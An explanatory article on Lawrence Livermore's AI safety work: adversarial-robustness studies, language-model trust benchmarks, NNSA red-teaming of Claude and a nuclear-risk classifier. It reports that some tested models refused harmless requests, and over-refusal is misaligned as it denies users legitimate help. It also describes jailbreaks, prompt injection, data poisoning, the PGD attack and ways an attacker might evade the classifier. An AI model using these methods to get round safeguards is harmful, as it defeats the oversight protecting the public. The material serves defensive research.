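# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's AI safety and security research

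## The laboratory and the AI safety meetings it has hosted

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) is a nuclear weapons design laboratory in Livermore, California. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns it, along with 16 other national laboratories, and a contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs it. Its main sponsor is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for US nuclear weapons. The laboratory also does research in fusion, supercomputing, biology and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of its AI researchers build tools for other scientists, while others study how AI systems fail, how attackers can fool them and when people can trust their answers. The government classifies much of the security work, and DOE often reports results for all its laboratories together, which makes Livermore's share hard to identify.

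Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dates from 1952. In fiscal year 2024 it had 9,563 employees and about $3.25 billion in funding, according to its *Lab at a Glance*. Roughly two thirds of the funding, $2.1 billion, came from Defense Programs, the NNSA office in charge of the weapons stockpile. Nonproliferation and counterterrorism programmes provided another $260 million, and DOE's Office of Science provided $97 million. The breakdown has no line for AI, so it doesn't show how much Livermore spends on AI safety.

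The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Since then, Livermore's experts have had to use old test data, computer simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether warheads still work. They assess three weapons in the active stockpile, the W80-1, the B83 and the W87-0, and they lead the design of the nuclear explosive package for two modernised warheads, the W80-4 and the W87-1. More than 5,000 staff contribute to this work. The simulations now make some use of machine learning and run on supercomputers such as El Capitan, which ranked as the world's fastest in late 2024.

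Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls many of its applications "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision could endanger people or cost a great deal. For example, if a machine-learning model misjudged how a warhead part ages, experts relying on it could approve a defective weapon or order expensive repairs to a sound one. They could not detonate the weapon to check the model's assessment.

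The laboratory's computer scientists therefore want to move from experimental machine learning to "assured" systems, which come with rigorous guarantees of robustness, fairness and privacy. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct or safe outputs when its inputs are unusual or deliberately altered. A guarantee is a proof that covers every input of some kind, such as every image that differs from the original by less than a set amount, whereas a test covers only the examples somebody thought to try.

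### Accident and attack

Two units do much of the AI work that Livermore makes public. One, the Data Science Institute, supports data science across the laboratory. In April 2024 its director, Brian Giera, and deputy director, Cindy Gonzales, were expanding the team because AI research at Livermore had grown quickly, according to LLNL's Data Science Institute (2024). The institute also helps with practical training. It developed a challenge problem for a 2026 clinic on doing scientific work with agentic AI tools, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nearly 100 students, mentors and staff took part, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

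The other unit, the Center for Applied Scientific Computing, is a research division that develops computational methods. Laboratory Directed Research and Development, the laboratory's internal research fund, often pays for early ideas. Several of the advances that Livermore now uses to certify warheads began with money from this fund, and the weapons programmes took over the cost once the ideas showed promise.

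Bhavya Kailkhura, a staff scientist, belongs to both units. He came to Livermore as an intern in 2015, after doctoral research on making reliable decisions from partly corrupt or deceptive data, and now leads the Data Science Institute's "Safe and Responsible AI" subject area. In the laboratory's profile of him, *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, Kailkhura divides the risks of AI into intentional and unintentional ones. Intentional risks come from adversaries who exploit the system, for example through a cyber-attack or data poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data). Unintentional risks arise when users misunderstand how the system works or where it is likely to fail.

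Testing a model for accidents differs from testing it against attacks. An engineer can estimate how often accidents will happen by running the model on a representative sample of cases. An attacker looks for the rare input on which the model fails, so a low average error rate is little evidence that the model can withstand attack. But the same weakness can cause accidents and help attackers. A model that misreads a blurred image may also misread one that somebody has altered on purpose, and the laboratory's list of real-world variations includes noise and data bias as well as adversarial corruption. Kailkhura also attributes accidents partly to people. A more accurate model does not help much if its users trust it on questions it cannot answer.

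### The spring 2024 workshop on AI safety

In spring 2024 the laboratory and the University of California held a joint workshop on AI safety at the University of California Livermore Collaboration Center, a three-building complex on the laboratory's east side. Participants came from DOE's national laboratories, universities and industry. According to the center's *News and Events*, the aim was "aligning strategies" for safe AI. The phrase refers to coordination between institutions, not to technical "alignment", which means making AI systems pursue what people intend.

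The two best-known guests were Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Both had already warned publicly that very capable AI might escape human control, and both had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Their concern does not fit neatly on either side of Kailkhura's division. They worry that a system could pursue a goal that its makers did not want and cannot easily take back, even if no outsider has attacked it and its users understand it reasonably well.

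The other six people in the workshop's group photograph worked at Livermore. Giera, Gonzales and Leno da Silva, the scientific outreach director, were from the Data Science Institute. Ruben Glatt directed the laboratory's Center for Advanced Signal and Image Sciences. Pat Falcone, the deputy director for science and technology, and Anup Singh, who headed engineering, were senior managers. Their presence suggests that interest in AI safety at Livermore extended beyond the research groups to senior management.

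The University of California Livermore Collaboration Center announced the meeting in its *Homepage News* on May 2, 2024, calling it a "crucial dialogue". A day later, the trade site EnterpriseAI (2024) carried the news under a headline about the urgency of AI safety measures. But a weapons scientist worried about poisoned data and a professor worried about loss of control can both call safety urgent and still disagree about what to fund first, or whether anyone should slow down.

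In a 2025 video, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory discussed how to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, safe and secure. Later that year, Giera and Gonzales wrote a primer on AI for California's legislators, though they do not present it as a product of the workshop.

### AI as a contest between states

On January 17 and 18, 2024, a few months before the safety workshop, Livermore's Center for Global Security Research brought together over 50 people to discuss AI and military strategy. They came from government, the armed forces, universities, technical fields and think tanks in the United States and allied countries. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the seven panels and draws 14 conclusions. It carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the government or the laboratory's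 contractor, so it is best read as a record of what this group thought.

The participants agreed that AI had advanced faster than anyone expected, but disagreed about how long this pace could last. Those who expected a slowdown pointed to the cost of computing power, the energy it uses and the shortage of skilled people. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million. One panel concluded that a handful of countries and companies would probably keep control of the most advanced models. It also thought no leader could be sure of staying ahead, because open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would let rivals follow quickly and cheaply.

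On safety, participants disagreed most sharply about open-source models. Anyone who has a copy of such a model can switch off its safeguards, and Buchanan and colleagues report that there was no robust way to prevent this. Some participants feared that hostile states or non-state groups would abuse the models. Others answered that models powerful enough for many kinds of malicious use would be available anyway, and that a ban would hold back people working on countermeasures. The dispute depends on how much an attacker would gain from an open model beyond what is already available. Closed models did not fully solve the problem either. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic red-teamed theirs, trying to make them produce harmful or forbidden results, but users could still "jailbreak" them with prompts that bypassed their restrictions.

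Biosecurity came up more often than any other concern. The panel on governance doubted that anyone could stop language models from helping a person to make a chemical or biological weapon, because the process is not complicated in theory and the information is freely available. It argued that governments could still do a good deal by enforcing existing law, since a person who synthesises a pathogen or releases a chemical agent is likely to commit noticeable crimes along the way. This approach only works if investigators notice in time, and a pathogen can spread after a single failure.

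Other participants complained that analysts too often exaggerate, announcing a new threat whenever a hostile group might combine AI with a related technology, without asking whether the group has suitable data, computing power, hardware and trained operators. AI surveillance systems, for example, needed a lot of computing power and still had only moderate precision in use.

The panel concluded that competition in AI, and the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, posed little risk to nuclear stability. It stressed that current systems had no power to launch weapons on their own. But it warned that AI used to advise decision-makers could have hidden biases and flaws, and that false information might reach a country's leaders during a crisis.

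The panel's argument about survivability is harder to reconcile with that calm. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. AI could weaken this confidence by speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, or strengthen it by improving concealment, for instance with underwater decoys that imitate the sound of a submarine. The panel could imagine an arms race between decoys and systems built to identify them. None of this requires AI to be involved in launch orders, so a promise to keep humans in charge of launches would not address the problem.

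Competition came up throughout the meeting. Buchanan and colleagues write that efforts at governance conflict directly with the perceived benefits of racing. The participants also distrusted the usual measures of who is ahead, such as money spent, articles published and patents filed. This makes restraint even harder, because a government that cannot tell whether it is leading will hesitate to slow down. The governance panel still held that nations must regulate AI early, including the most advanced models. It preferred flexible rules, with some form of disclosure, licensing or auditing, to a single fixed treaty.

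The group judged language models unfit for national security missions at that point, for reasons that covered both sides of Kailkhura's distinction between accidents and attacks. Models hallucinated, accidentally presenting false statements as true. They were also open to attack through poisoned data and through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. In November 2025 the government nevertheless launched the Genesis Mission, which joins AI models to the data, experiments and supercomputers of the DOE laboratories.

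### A primer for California's lawmakers

In the same month, the two heads of the Data Science Institute and a Livermore colleague addressed lawmakers, most of whom do not build software, in *AI in Eight Pages* (Giera, Gonzales and Donnison, 2025). *AI in Eight Pages* sorts the risks of AI into technical, economic and social ones, and lists ten common ways AI fails. Two of the ten involve someone trying to fool the system, either through an adversarial attack, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit, or through spoofing, such as unlocking a phone with a printed photograph.

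The other eight types of failure can happen without malicious intent. A navigation tool may send drivers down a closed road because its model is out of date. An inspection system that learned from one camera setup may stop working when a factory upgrades its lighting. A server crash can disable an emergency room's triage tool. Because this is a count of types rather than incidents, it doesn't show which failures do the most harm, but it is a useful corrective for a legislator who thinks AI security is mainly about hackers.

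Giera and colleagues expect AI to disrupt white-collar work in IT, finance and law first, and to disrupt farming and the skilled trades less. The social risks they list include loss of privacy, misinformation, data centres' use of energy and water, and the dependence people may develop on chatbots they use for therapy or companionship. They suggest safeguards for data, computing hardware, models and deployment, including openness about where training data come from, limits on access to specialised models that could be used for harm, and procedures for responding to incidents.

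The Livermore Lab Foundation, a charity that supports the laboratory, paid for an AI primer for state lawmakers. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education (CFCE), a nonprofit affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, supported the work, and Livermore researchers briefed legislators in Sacramento. In its announcement, *LLNL, CFCE and Livermore Lab Foundation release AI primer for state lawmakers*, the laboratory describes the primer as unbiased and says it advocates no specific legislation.

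That is accurate for individual bills. Giera and colleagues describe several California measures without asking anyone to vote for more. One of them, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish their safety and security protocols and protects whistleblowers. But they also express opinions in the primer, favouring incentives for companies to be more open about their models and training data, and governance that does not stifle progress. A business group could be expected to like the view on governance, and readers should know who backed the work. But the incentives are meant to get companies to disclose more, which counts against the idea that the backers simply got the text they wanted.

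The primer's choice of risks may matter more than the money. It does not mention biological weapons, the most frequent worry at the January 2024 workshop. Its only reference to losing control of AI, a risk Bengio and Russell had done much to publicise, is a remark that giving AI more authority over decisions in workflows can have unintended consequences.

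## Experiments on robustness and trustworthiness

An adversarial attack, such as the altered stop sign in the primer, can rely on changes too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and two Livermore colleagues investigated why nobody had managed to stop such attacks even on a very easy task. The task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny photographs that each belong to one of ten classes, such as horse, ship or truck. Good neural networks classify nearly all the unaltered test photographs correctly, but under attack the best networks before this study got only about 71% right.

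### How the attack works and how to train against it

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. The attacker in this study could change every number by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108. In the paper's notation, the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest one. The 8 is divided by 255 because the researchers rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1.

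To find a damaging change, the attacker calculates which way to nudge each value so that the network's error grows, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. If a value drifts past the limit, the attacker trims it back. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and it needs access to the network's inner workings. Adversarial training applies the same procedure to the training images, so that the network learns from attacked pictures. For a single image, the network's worst-case loss is:

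$$W(x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Training then seeks the lowest average of these losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[W(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the network with adjustable numbers, or parameters, $\theta$. The loss $L$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero. The maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change to each image, $\mathbb{E}$ averages these losses over the images, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize this average.

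Suppose there are only two images, a horse and a ship. The network gives "horse" a probability of 90% on the unaltered picture, a loss of 0.11. One allowed change lowers the probability to 60% (a loss of 0.51) and another lowers it to 20%, so the horse's maximum loss is 1.61. Even the worst change to the ship leaves "ship" at 90%, a loss of 0.11. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the average of these two maximum losses, which is 0.86. Ordinary training uses only the unaltered pictures, where both losses are 0.11 or less, so there would be little to correct.

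Trying every allowed change to an image is infeasible, so the Livermore team approximated the worst one with ten PGD steps per image. Each round of training therefore took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The team also used a version of the loss that accounts for accuracy on unaltered images, because a network can lose that accuracy as it becomes more robust.

### A scaling law for robustness

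Larger networks and more data usually improve ordinary accuracy. Brian Bartoldson, who led the study, told LLNL that their effect on robustness had been less clear because a larger model might also have more vulnerabilities. The team, paid by the laboratory's internal research fund, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so the team produced the rest with image generators. The team deliberately varied the quality of these synthetic images and measured that quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A lower score is better, and zero would mean no measured difference between the two sets. Scores for the seven generator settings ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

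Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted an equation, known as a scaling law, to the results. With $F$ standing for the FID, it simplifies to:

$$L = A N^{-\alpha} + B (1+F)^{\zeta} D^{-\beta} + E (1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The fit gave exponents of 0.24 for network size ($\alpha$) and 0.23 for the number of images ($\beta$). The two exponents for image quality were −0.28 ($\zeta$) and 0.16 ($\epsilon$), and the constants were 6.69 for $A$, 9.89 for $B$ and 0.48 for $E$. The first term is the loss from too small a network, and the second is the loss from too few images. The last term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the given quality.

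Because the exponents are close to a quarter, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Poor images also raise the last term. At an FID of 1.76, it is 0.56 rather than 0.48, and adding more images of the same quality cannot remove the difference.

The equation accurately predicted results on two datasets that the team had left out of the fitting. It did less well with the worst images included, so the team also fitted a more complicated equation, which led to similar conclusions.

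According to the law, the previous leading method had trained too large a network on too few images. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about one point better than a predecessor with 267 million. The team's largest run used 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, some of them repeats. It reached 73.71% accuracy on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This was a record at the time, about three points above the previous best.

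The law also implied a maximum accuracy of about 90%, which is the result of putting the lowest possible loss, 0.48, into the team's linear formula, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. For images with an FID of 1.76, the same calculation gives only about 83%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

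That estimate extends the curve by a factor of several hundred million beyond the largest run and assumes perfect synthetic images, which nobody had. A better training method would also change the fitted numbers. The exact ceiling is therefore uncertain, but the case against relying on size alone still holds, because even a much lower compute requirement would be far too high for a problem with ten classes and tiny pictures.

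### Images that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the equation was wrong, or that some attacked images were impossible to classify. To find out which, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too. They were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images, although the attack had changed each colour value by at most 8.

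The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their label said. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. One altered picture of a horse, for example, looked like a dog, and a network that called it a dog would lose a point on the benchmark even though most people would give the same answer.

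On average, the three people identified about 64% of the 2,629 images. Assuming they would also have identified the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The two estimates are strikingly close, but that agreement rests on three raters, all from the team. The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, so they explain most, but not all, of the missing ten points. The attack also targeted one particular network. Earlier research had found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so the human figure might fall if the networks improved. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a robust network could therefore help someone make images that deceive people.

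*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), a study from Stanford University and the security company Aisle, attributes more of the problem to the networks. The researchers examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including Livermore's. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. Their main measure is $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance in one direction. It equals 3 if the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others.

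Natural photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10. The images that an ordinary network assigned to one class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and for the most robust networks the figure was still about 250. The images an ordinary network labels as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of possible images, and most of them look like noise to a person. Any photograph of a dog has one of these "cats" close by, which would explain why a small change can fool the network. Across the 18 networks, lower dimension was associated with higher robustness.

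This supports the Livermore finding that existing methods leave networks well short of human vision. It also qualifies the explanation of the ceiling, because removing invalid images from the test would not change the gap between 250 and 10. Both accounts can be true if faulty labels explain most of the last ten points and the networks' loose concepts explain much of the distance below that. But Salvatore and colleagues only observed a correlation in networks others had trained, and did not reduce a network's dimension directly to see whether it became more robust.

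### From images to language

LLNL connects the image research to a more alarming case, in which an attacker gets a model to reveal information that could help to make a weapon, but the experiment did not test this. Text has no obvious counterpart to a limit of 8 on each colour value, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. The ceiling of 90% and the estimate of 10³⁰ calculations therefore don't apply to language models.

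The problem with labels may also affect tests of language models. Testers who disguise forbidden requests have to check that each one still asks for the forbidden thing. If an attacker rewords a question about explosives until it becomes an ordinary chemistry question, a helpful answer does not count as a failure. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models may have the same underlying weakness as image networks, since a vast number of gibberish sequences could make a model confident about its next word. They did not measure this, but propose studying it in future work.

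Livermore researchers took part in two other 2024 studies of language models, both of which measured more than resistance to attack. Lehigh University led one of them, TrustLLM, which Bhavya Kailkhura co-authored. According to LLNL, the team reviewed more than 600 papers and tested 16 models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on 30 public datasets. The team defined eight dimensions of trustworthiness, and according to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), the benchmark covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. The other two, transparency and accountability, were harder to measure. One privacy test used half a million emails from the energy company Enron to see whether models would leak personal details.

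None of the models did well on everything. Most refused to give out private information when told to follow a privacy policy, but the best model at identifying stereotypes was right only 65% of the time. Results on unexpected inputs varied widely. Some models treated harmless requests as dangerous, which made them look safer but less useful. A test that only counts refusals of harmful requests would give full marks to a model that refused everything. Companies have since replaced all the leading models of that time, so the scores are out of date, but false alarms are a problem for any safety test based on refusals.

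TrustLLM also found that more capable models tended to be more trustworthy. This is encouraging, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. A model might recognise more stereotypes because it is better at language tasks, even if its makers did nothing specific about fairness.

### What compression does to trust

Organisations often compress a language model so that it runs faster or fits on cheaper hardware. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) asked whether a compressed model that keeps its general ability also keeps its trustworthiness. Kailkhura, Bartoldson and James Diffenderfer from Livermore were among the co-authors. The team applied five compression methods to three 13-billion-parameter models (two versions of Llama 2 and one of Vicuna), as listed in the paper under *Compressed Large Language Models*.

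Two of the methods use quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the storage for a model with 13 billion parameters from about 26 gigabytes to 6.5. The other three methods use pruning, which sets the parameters that seem to matter least to zero (half of all parameters at 50% sparsity).

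| Compression | Effect on trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 bits | About the same as the original, with some gains in ethics and fairness |
| Quantization to 3 bits | Significantly worse |
| Pruning to 50% sparsity | Significantly worse |

The difference between 4-bit and 3-bit models is the most useful result for anyone deploying a model. Hong and colleagues warn that ordinary performance tests don't reveal the extra risk at 3 bits, so an engineer who checked only whether the model still answered everyday questions could miss it. *Decoding Compressed Trust* also reports that larger models were not always safer. Some models trained from the start with 7 billion parameters did better than 13-billion-parameter models on fairness and resistance to attack.

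The results cover a few models and methods from 2023 and 2024, so 4 bits may not be a safe limit for every later model. Other researchers have since studied the same question for low-rank compression, which replaces a large table of parameters with the product of two smaller ones. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) describes the trade-off between efficiency and trustworthiness as still underexplored.

### Extra reasoning as a defence

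By 2025, AI companies had begun improving their models by letting them reason for longer before answering. OpenAI researchers found that longer reasoning also helped models resist many text attacks. It helped much less against altered images. On one set of these images, attacks on OpenAI's o1 model succeeded 46% of the time, and the rate fell only to 39% with the most reasoning tested.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in which a model can use reasoning to resist an attack only if it can still make sense of the attacked image. This depends on whether it saw similar data in training. Extra reasoning should therefore help most when a model is already fairly robust. Four of the five authors worked at Livermore, including Bartoldson and Kailkhura, and LLNL lists the paper among its contributions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning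 conference.

The team compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The ordinary version had no adversarial training. FARE had light adversarial training, applied only to the part that processes images. Delta2, which Bartoldson and Kailkhura helped build earlier in 2025, had adversarial training throughout. In one test, an attacker altered a picture to make the model misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the team added a sentence to the prompt giving the correct answer, with an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. Repeating the sentence made the model do more computation. The table shows the average number of PGD steps the attacker needed, so higher numbers mean a more robust model.

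| Model | Largest change per colour value | No defence | Sentence repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64 | 25.4 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16 | Attack failed | Attack failed |

The most robust model gained by far the most against large changes, whether measured in steps or as a proportion. FARE gained more when the attacker was limited to smaller changes, which were closer to those in FARE's training. But a real defender could not put the correct answer in the prompt, and reading a sentence five times is a crude substitute for reasoning.

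A more realistic test used 200 attacked photographs and asked the models to describe each picture before choosing from 30 labels. Describing the picture first raised Delta2's accuracy from 62% to 73% and FARE's from 56% to 65.5%. Ordinary LLaVA rose from 38% to 44.5%. McDonald and colleagues count this as no significant benefit, but their threshold was strict, and the improvement would have passed the more common one. With only 200 pictures, LLaVA's result is better read as a smaller, less certain gain than as no gain. Size did not make up for a lack of robustness. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, improved only from 27% to 27.5% on a harder version of the test with 1,000 labels.

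The team then gave light adversarial training to the image-processing part of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Thousands of words of extra reasoning clearly improved this model's results on attacked pictures but helped the original model little. On a picture of a weevil, the adversarially trained model mentioned the snout 28 times and classified the insect correctly. The original mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and misclassified the insect. The experiments ran on a single machine with four graphics processors, far less computing power than would be needed for human-level robustness under the 2024 scaling law.

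All these attacks altered images, so they provide little evidence about whether the same approach would stop a cleverly worded text request. Delta2 was also less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered photographs. Without any extra reasoning, it classified 62% correctly, compared with LLaVA's 69.5%. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training mainly for models in security applications, where an attack is likely enough to justify the lost accuracy.

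## Testing AI models for national-security risks

To test whether a language model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to recognise a helpful answer. Most employees of an AI company cannot tell whether a plausible answer about weapons physics would help a weapons designer or waste their time. The people who can tell have classified knowledge, and many of them work for NNSA and its weapons laboratories. US law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, so they cannot simply give the company the correct answers, and even marking a model's answers right or wrong could reveal a secret.

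In April 2024, NNSA therefore began its own red-teaming of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot programme later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders don't know whether the testers got anything dangerous out of either model. It is also unclear whether any of the testers came from Livermore, since the public accounts mention only NNSA.

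### Building a classifier without sharing secrets

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began developing a way to spot dangerous conversations as they happen. In August 2025, Anthropic announced the resulting nuclear-risk classifier, which separates worrying nuclear content from harmless nuclear content in conversations with Claude.

NNSA used what it learned from red-teaming to draw up a list of signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Two teams at the company then turned the list into a working classifier.

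Testing the classifier was difficult because NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic describes this as the most challenging part of the project. The company could not hand over real conversations, so it used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked the scores against the correct labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

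This arrangement let NNSA correct the classifier without explaining the physics behind each correction, but it also means outsiders cannot check the labels. The announcement does not include the list of indicators, and it does not say whether the published scores come from new prompts or from ones Anthropic had already used to improve the classifier.

Anthropic thanks NNSA and the "DOE national laboratories" for their work on the classifier, but does not say which laboratories took part. Livermore is a plausible participant because it is one of NNSA's three weapons laboratories, but this does not establish that it was involved. When Anthropic later listed its past projects with DOE, it described the classifier as joint work with NNSA and listed the introduction of Claude at Livermore separately.

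### What the published figures mean

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Together these figures reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind there were. All the errors were missed worrying prompts, so if $c$ is the share of prompts that were worrying:

$$0.052 \times c = 0.038, \quad \text{so } c \approx 0.73$$

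In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been worrying and 80 harmless. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the worrying ones. Its overall accuracy depends on this mix, and it would have scored 97.4% if half the prompts had been harmless.

A perfect score on about 80 harmless prompts is encouraging but limited evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of getting all 80 right. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones in real use, so even a tiny false-alarm rate matters.

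Suppose a company screens 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are truly worrying. (These numbers are invented, as is the false-alarm rate.) Most of the 10 million are about recipes, homework or computer code, which a nuclear classifier would rarely flag, so assume that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the day's results would be:

| Conversations | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
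|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be a real concern. To raise that to about half, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below that level, it would have to test about 300,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm, compared with about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%.

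Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The company corrected these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together and so had enough context to show that people were discussing current events. A second check like this is a sensible answer to the problem in the table, because it reviews only the 10,000 or so flagged conversations and can examine each more closely. But Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations, with or without the second step.

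The company's best evidence that the classifier works came from its own red-teamers, who triggered it during routine tests with deliberately worrying prompts, without knowing it was in use. This makes the test more realistic in one way, since nobody had chosen the prompts to make the classifier look good. But the red-teamers weren't trying to evade it. A real attacker might disguise a question or spread it over many conversations, and the published results don't show how well the classifier detects such attempts.

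### Objections and later use

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers the promise behind the classifier "security theater". She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry. According to the institute's summary of the argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless.

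One reply is that a model could be dangerous without containing any secret information. It might collect scattered public facts, explain them to someone who could not understand them alone, and point out mistakes. A capable model might also work out steps that do not appear in its training data. Anthropic similarly justifies the work as a way to monitor dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. The classifier could also help identify people trying to build a weapon, even if Claude's answers are useless to them.

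On the other hand, a would-be bomb-maker also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply. NNSA's red-teaming probably produced the best evidence on how much a model would help someone who has the material, but the findings are secret, so the public can't tell whether Khlaaf is right.

The classifier also covers only Claude. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build their own versions. The concern about open models raised at the January 2024 workshop would still apply, because users of those models could switch off such a filter.

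A political dispute has since put the partnership in doubt. In early 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). DOE does not appear to have published the outcome. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so the company could keep using it without the government. But it would lose the experts who wrote the indicators and checked the labels, who would be hard to replace.

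### The 2024 agreement and the task force

The partnership with Anthropic covered one company and one kind of weapon. In the summer of 2024, DOE and the Commerce Department signed a broader agreement on testing AI models, which they announced that October. The Commerce Department took part through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose new AI Safety Institute evaluated advanced models. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* divides the work by type of risk and by whether the tests are classified:

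| Risk | DOE's role | Commerce's role |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Leads classified and unclassified tests | None specified |
| Chemical and biological | Carries out classified and unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | None specified | Leads unclassified tests |

DOE may test models before and after their release. Commerce leads negotiations with companies for access to the models, which should spare each company from negotiating separately with every agency. DOE can share classified results with Commerce staff who have the right clearance and a need to know. It also offers its supercomputers and classified cloud systems for the tests.

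The agreement lasts five years, but either department can leave with 30 days' notice. It is not legally binding and provides no money. It gives neither department power over companies, so Commerce has to persuade them to hand over their models. Staff from the national laboratories take part "at the direction of DOE or NNSA". The agreement does not assign any work to Livermore by name.

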